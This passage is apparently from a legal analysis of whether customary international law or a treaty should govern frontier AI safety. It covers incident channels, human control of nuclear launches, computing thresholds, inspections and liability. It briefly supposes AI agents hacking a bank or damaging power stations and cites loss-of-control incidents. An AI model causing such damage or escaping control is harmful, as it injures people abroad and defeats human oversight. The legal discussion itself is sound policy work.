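In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents. The American fact sheet refers to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese version uses "AI" instead of "SI" but otherwise differs very little; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts. The close match is good evidence that the two governments agreed on something. But the White House gave no starting date, and InfoCom, a Greek technology site, notes that it remains unclear which incidents justify using the channel and what each side must disclose.

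The commitment is also part of a trade negotiation. China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the two countries' economic consultations, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the channel in November as a way for the two countries to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He gave avoiding misunderstanding and shared risks as the reasons for the dialogue, which are good policy reasons rather than legal ones.

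After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The written statements released after the talks did not include the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's news agency gave a broader account, in which Xi urged the two countries to ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

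A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. But the minister's words were precise and on record. Even if Trump and Xi did bind their countries in Shenzhen, they would have made an agreement between two states, not a customary rule for all states.

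On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The terms reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) include a dialogue on nuclear risks but nothing on AI in nuclear command. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

### American objections to international rules

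The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. VOA reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open US technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

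American votes at the UN are consistent with these remarks. The United States supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports its explanation that the text might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour of its scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against, and an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach", according to Newsday. China voted for the panel and wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

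These objections are mostly to new institutions and regulation. A state can refuse to join an AI agency and still accept a duty to warn a neighbour, so the American remarks are too general to make the United States a persistent objector to any particular rule. However, the remarks make it very hard to argue that the United States accepts a new rule. China's support for the UN does not show acceptance of one either, because a preference for negotiating there implies nothing about what the law already requires.

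The existing rules also differ. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while South Korea's reference point is roughly 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties but fall below South Korea's reference point. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident and New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These differences rule out a customary threshold or deadline, though a custom could still form on the point that the laws share.

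Most of the UN's 193 members have no law on frontier models. Few of them host a developer that such a law could cover, so their inaction is poor evidence that they reject a duty. But it does mean that the existing practice comes from a small group of states.

### Publishing a safety framework

The publication duty has the least support of the three candidates. California requires publication, and New York will from January. The EU AI Act only obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to document their work for regulators, though Sofi counts parts of it as a publication duty too. Companies that sign a voluntary European code of practice agree to send a framework to the AI Office and to publish a summary where necessary. China does not appear to require publication, and the White House Accord does not call for a published framework.

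That leaves two American states and, in part, a voluntary European code. No government in any of these places has argued that one country owes another a published framework. A customary rule does not exist, and the evidence does not show one forming.

### Reporting serious incidents

Reporting has wider support, since the EU, California and New York have legislated on it and Chinese guidance recommends it. The definitions already partly overlap. SB 53, for example, covers the theft of model weights and loss-of-control events.

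But these reports go to the developer's own regulators, who need not tell any other government. EU regulators may learn of an American model's failure from the company, because the EU law covers models sold in Europe, but Kenya or Peru would learn nothing. Kenya could better argue that it must be warned by relying on the old duty to warn of a known physical danger than on all these reporting laws combined.

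Only the channel between Washington and Beijing provides for one government to alert another. A customary rule can form between just two states. The International Court of Justice recognised one in 1960, when it found that Portugal had a right to move civilians and goods across Indian territory between its enclaves. But that right rested on more than 125 years of constant practice. The AI channel dates from September 2026, and neither government has said it is legally required to use it.

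### Human control over nuclear weapons

Human control over nuclear weapons is the closest of the three to custom. None of the nine nuclear-armed states, whose conduct matters most here, is known to have let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union came nearest with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after its leaders were dead, but by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to order the launch. Britain, France and the United States have publicly committed to human control, and China joined the United States in affirming the need for it.

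A sceptic would answer that much of this conduct is secret and that all nine states voted against or abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution demanding such control. The secrecy is a serious problem because hidden practice does not help create custom.

The votes are less damaging to the case for a customary rule because the reasons reported for them do not include a right to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that Britain, France and the United States objected because the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems, and that China abstained for similar reasons. Russia considered it premature to discuss the matter at the UN before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the text left out other risks and ignored differences in how states manage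 their arsenals.

The practice of keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons is fairly consistent as far as anyone can see, and no government defends the opposite. But for now it is a shared policy that states have not accepted as law. Keeping a person in charge is so obviously prudent that a government would do it without any legal rule, which makes restraint alone very weak evidence of one.

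### Official acts that would change the judgment

A written statement by the United States, China and Russia that international law forbids leaving a nuclear launch to a machine would do the most to establish a customary rule. It would turn the "need" for human control that the United States and China affirmed in 2024 into an obligation, and it would include Russia, which has so far given the weakest public assurance. The other six nuclear-armed states could then publish policies in the same terms. The 2025 resolution already urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming human control, so these six would only have to add that they consider such control legally required.

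Protests would also count as evidence. If one country announced that an AI system could launch its missiles on its own, and the others condemned this as illegal, they would be treating human control as a legal rule. If they called it only reckless, that would be evidence against the rule.

For incident reporting to become a customary duty, states would need to warn each other of incidents and say that they are legally bound to do so. For example, Washington might promptly give China and Kenya such a warning after an American AI agent damaged power stations in both countries. A few such warnings from several states would be stronger evidence of such a duty than another dozen national reporting laws. A federal statute on safety frameworks would strengthen the evidence of state practice, but Congress or the president would still have to say that the United States owes other countries a legal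 duty to have the frameworks published.

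## Which AI safety duties would need a treaty

Customary law could one day oblige governments to warn each other of AI incidents, but it could not set up an office to receive the warnings. Many AI safety proposals depend on something that state practice rarely produces by itself, such as an exact number, an institution, a promise that binds a state only while others keep theirs, or consent to a court's jurisdiction. When states have wanted these things in other fields, they have usually written a treaty.

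### Thresholds and deadlines

A numerical threshold can become customary law only after states have converged on it, and even people who want an AI treaty disagree about where to set it. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and found training thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ computing operations, a 10,000-fold range. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the computation used in initial training or also the computation used to improve the model later and to run it. States cannot settle these questions by applying the duty to take reasonable care, because several of the answers are reasonable.

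Treaty negotiators can choose a numerical threshold. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons underground, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on how to measure each other's explosions. An AI threshold would need similar measurement rules, since outsiders cannot easily count the operations in a training run.

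A threshold for AI would also go out of date. One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues describe would have its parties review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers want a review every couple of months. A treaty can allow for such updates. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority of the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds even those that voted against it.

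Fixed deadlines for reporting need a treaty for the same reason. Custom requires a prompt warning of a known physical danger, and even the convention that followed Chernobyl sets no limit in hours. The International Health Regulations, binding rules that governments adopted under the founding treaty of the World Health Organization (WHO), require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international health emergency. A 72-hour rule for AI incidents would also need to specify who receives the report and when the 72 hours begin, especially if a company learns of an incident weeks before its government does.

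### Licences and inspections

Custom might eventually require every state to license dangerous AI training at home, but it could not create an international body to grant the licences. A treaty would have to settle who appoints and pays the body's staff and who hears appeals. States created such a body for deep-seabed mining through the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which a company needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority.

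The United States never joined that convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in the same international areas. An AI licensing body without the United States would have a worse problem, because it would have no authority over most of the leading developers.

International inspection needs the host state's consent. Inspectors who entered a data centre without it would violate the state's sovereignty, and a state's duty to supervise companies does not require it to let foreigners check that supervision. States that join the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention consent in advance. The convention's inspectors routinely visit privately owned chemical plants, and any party can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory. No government made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years, so a treaty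 right to inspect may do little if using it amounts to a public accusation.

Supporters of AI inspections point out that computing hardware is physical and comes from few suppliers, which makes it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" (a phrase Scholefield and colleagues quote). Inspectors could count the chips in a building, but it would be much harder for them to establish what the chips had been computing.

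### A shared halt to training

A government that stops its own developers while a rival continues may lose its lead without making anyone much safer, so a halt is attractive mainly if the others halt too. The customary duty of prevention, by contrast, binds each state whether or not others comply. If China neglected it, the United States would still owe the duty to every other state.

Nuclear testing shows how fragile an informal halt can be. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. A training run inside a data centre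 is more like an underground test because it is hard to detect from a distance.

A treaty can also make each country's restraint depend on the others' restraint. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, allows parties to suspend a treaty in some circumstances after another party materially breaches it (Article 60). A government considering a halt to training would want to know that it could resume if a rival cheated.

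### Compensation without fault

In November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Under customary international law, however large the loss, Barbados could claim compensation from the laboratory's home state only by showing that the state had breached a duty, normally by failing to take reasonable care.

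Under liability without fault, the injured party does not have to prove carelessness. The clearest example between states is the 1972 convention on damage by space objects. A launching state must pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground, even if it took every precaution. A state counts as a launching state if the object was launched from its territory, so it is also liable for private rockets launched there. The United States, Russia and China have joined. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

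Some scholars believe that custom already imposes liability without proof of fault for exceptionally dangerous activities, but little state practice supports this view. In 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million after fallout from a nuclear test had injured Japanese fishermen, but it expressly left open whether the law required the payment. The Soviet Union paid other countries nothing for the Chernobyl accident. In 2006 the International Law Commission recommended only that states "should" make the operators of hazardous activities liable without proof of fault.

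An AI treaty would have to specify who pays for damage. The space convention makes the state pay, whereas treaties on nuclear power make the plant's operator liable, require it to carry insurance and allow its liability to be capped. The nuclear arrangement would suit a developer that runs a model on its own servers, but it would be harsher on one whose published model was altered by a stranger and used in an attack.

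Victims would still have to prove which system did the damage. That is usually easy with a fallen satellite, but it may be impossible after a cyberattack if the attackers could have used any of five similar models.

### A court that can hear the case

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, so a treaty can give an injured country a right to sue there but customary law cannot. The United States could sue Iran over the Tehran hostages largely because both countries had joined protocols that gave the Court jurisdiction over disputes about diplomats and consuls.

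States can withdraw their consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. In 2005 the United States left the protocol that gave the Court jurisdiction over consular disputes, a year after Mexico had used it to win a case about Mexican prisoners on death row. It left the equivalent protocol for diplomatic disputes in 2018. Both the United States and China refused to accept the Court's automatic jurisdiction when they joined the Genocide Convention. An AI treaty that required disputes to go to a court might therefore lose the two parties it most needs.

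### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. On 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only one ratification, from the European Union, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least three members, such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine, still have to ratify.

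The United States has signed the treaty, which obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. China cannot sign because it took no part in the drafting. It could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if the parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

The convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. Article 16 could still be useful, because an epidemic would threaten the right to life. It requires parties to adopt measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, including, "where appropriate", tests before a system's first use. Parties must also consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but each party decides this for itself.

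Three exclusions limit how much the convention could do about frontier AI:

- National security. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". The activities must still comply with other international law.
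- Defence. The convention does not cover matters of national defence at all.
- Research. It does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A test that let an agent into a hospital's network would probably meet that condition, but much dangerous work before release would not.

Parties may also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024). Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. A government could thus argue that it complies by encouraging its AI companies to keep their own promises. Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law quoted by SecurityWeek, called the wording of the convention's principles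 and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats".

The convention would require parties to report on their compliance, maintain independent oversight bodies at home and exchange information about serious risks, including risks found in research. But it contains no computing threshold, reporting deadline in hours or international inspectorate, and parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Even if it entered into force, it would provide almost nothing on the list of things custom cannot supply.

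### Two designs for a new treaty

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examine a framework convention on AI, a treaty that sets general obligations and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Governments used this method to protect the ozone layer. Their 1985 convention contained few specific duties, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on ozone-depleting chemicals two years later. The alternative is a separate treaty for each problem, with no common structure.

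Villalobos and Maas admit that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They therefore favour a hybrid with a wide scope and, from the start, specific duties where states already agree. On present evidence, those areas of agreement might be warnings about serious incidents and human control over nuclear weapons, but would not include licensing.

This design makes it easier to begin, but a state can join the convention and stay out of the protocols. The United States joined the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets. It might do the same with a protocol on computing thresholds.

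Scholefield and colleagues would put the demanding duties into the treaty itself. Above a computing threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Several other proposals they review go further and would allow training above a second, higher threshold only in a joint international laboratory. One would ban training completely above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

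The conditional treaty would supply a number, an institution and a power to stop, but it relies on tests that may be inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science and cite the British institute's view that it cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty would therefore have to specify what happens when auditors are unsure. Some researchers want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, while others assume that regulators must demonstrate the danger. Customary international law does not require developers to prove that a model is safe, so a treaty that did would create new law.

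American opposition is a bigger obstacle. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A foreign network with the power to pause American companies seems to fit that description as closely as any proposal could.

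### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, campaigners launched a narrower appeal at the UN, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that they will never permit. It also asks that these red lines be operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it.

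The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, which helps explain how it attracted so many signatures. Its examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. It describes the nuclear ban as a principle the United States and China have already agreed on. They did agree politically, but their 2024 statement did not mention a legal duty.

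Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026 and are very unlikely to do so before the deadline. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking them to agree on red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, have two more years to run.

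Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he asked them only "to begin discussions", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Berliner Zeitung describes the summit's final declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

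The framework that UN Secretary-General Guterres wants for AI risks might not be a treaty. He asked the Security Council for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons but only for a "multilateral framework" on AI risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Even without a treaty, voluntary red lines could influence what counts as reasonable care.

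### When a treaty binds outsiders

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party without its consent. The United States never ratified the Convention, but this rule also binds it as customary international law. An AI treaty without the two main host states would therefore leave both free to continue as before, subject to their existing obligations.

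Article 38 allows for a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty by becoming custom, but this can be slow and uncertain. France did not join the 1963 test ban and continued to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice, and Australia argued that general international law now prohibited such tests. The Court never decided whether it did, because France announced that it would stop the tests and the Court treated that promise as binding. China, also outside the treaty, tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

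Treaty parties can put pressure on outsiders without binding them. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with states that had not joined, which gave them a strong reason to join. President Macron of France has suggested something similar for AI. dpa-AFX reports that he wants companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government have signed, before they gain access to markets. This could influence American developers that sell in Europe, but it would have little effect on a model that a company trains and uses only at home.

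### Whether asking for a treaty concedes that no duty exists

A host government could argue against the treaty's campaigners that their demand for new rules proves the existing ones do not cover AI, because nobody needs to negotiate a duty that states already have. The argument has some force, since states do sometimes write treaties because the general law differs from the rule they want.

The presence of a duty in a treaty does not show that the duty is absent from customary law, because states often put existing duties into treaties. In the *Nicaragua* case, a condition that the United States had attached to its acceptance of jurisdiction prevented the International Court of Justice from applying the UN Charter. The United States argued that the Court could not apply customary rules on force instead, because the Charter had absorbed them. The Court disagreed and held that a customary rule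 continues to exist beside a treaty rule with the same content. Similarly, under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty must still perform any duty in it that binds the state independently of the treaty.

Guterres told the Security Council that states needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Customary law lacks these details. Asking for them is compatible with a general duty to prevent serious physical harm, just as asking for a speed limit does not imply that drivers are currently allowed to drive recklessly.

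The danger is greater if the treaty text does not distinguish old duties from new ones. The Council of Europe's explanatory report offers a partial model. According to the report, the convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations, and its binding provisions help parties carry out the ones they already have. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation, so it would be better to make the distinction in the articles of a future treaty.

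One article of the treaty might state that customary law already obliges every state to take appropriate measures against significant physical harm to other states, including harm from AI. The next could begin "Each party further undertakes" and introduce the licence, the threshold and the 72-hour deadline. A third could provide that nothing in the treaty reduces duties under customary law. Then a state that refused to join could not easily argue that it had no duty to act, and a party could not claim that the new procedures had replaced its customary duty.

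Proposing the first article would be risky. If the United States or China insisted on removing the reference to AI, its lawyers could later cite the deletion as evidence that states had not accepted the duty. The third article would be easier to agree on, because a government can leave existing duties untouched without admitting what they are.
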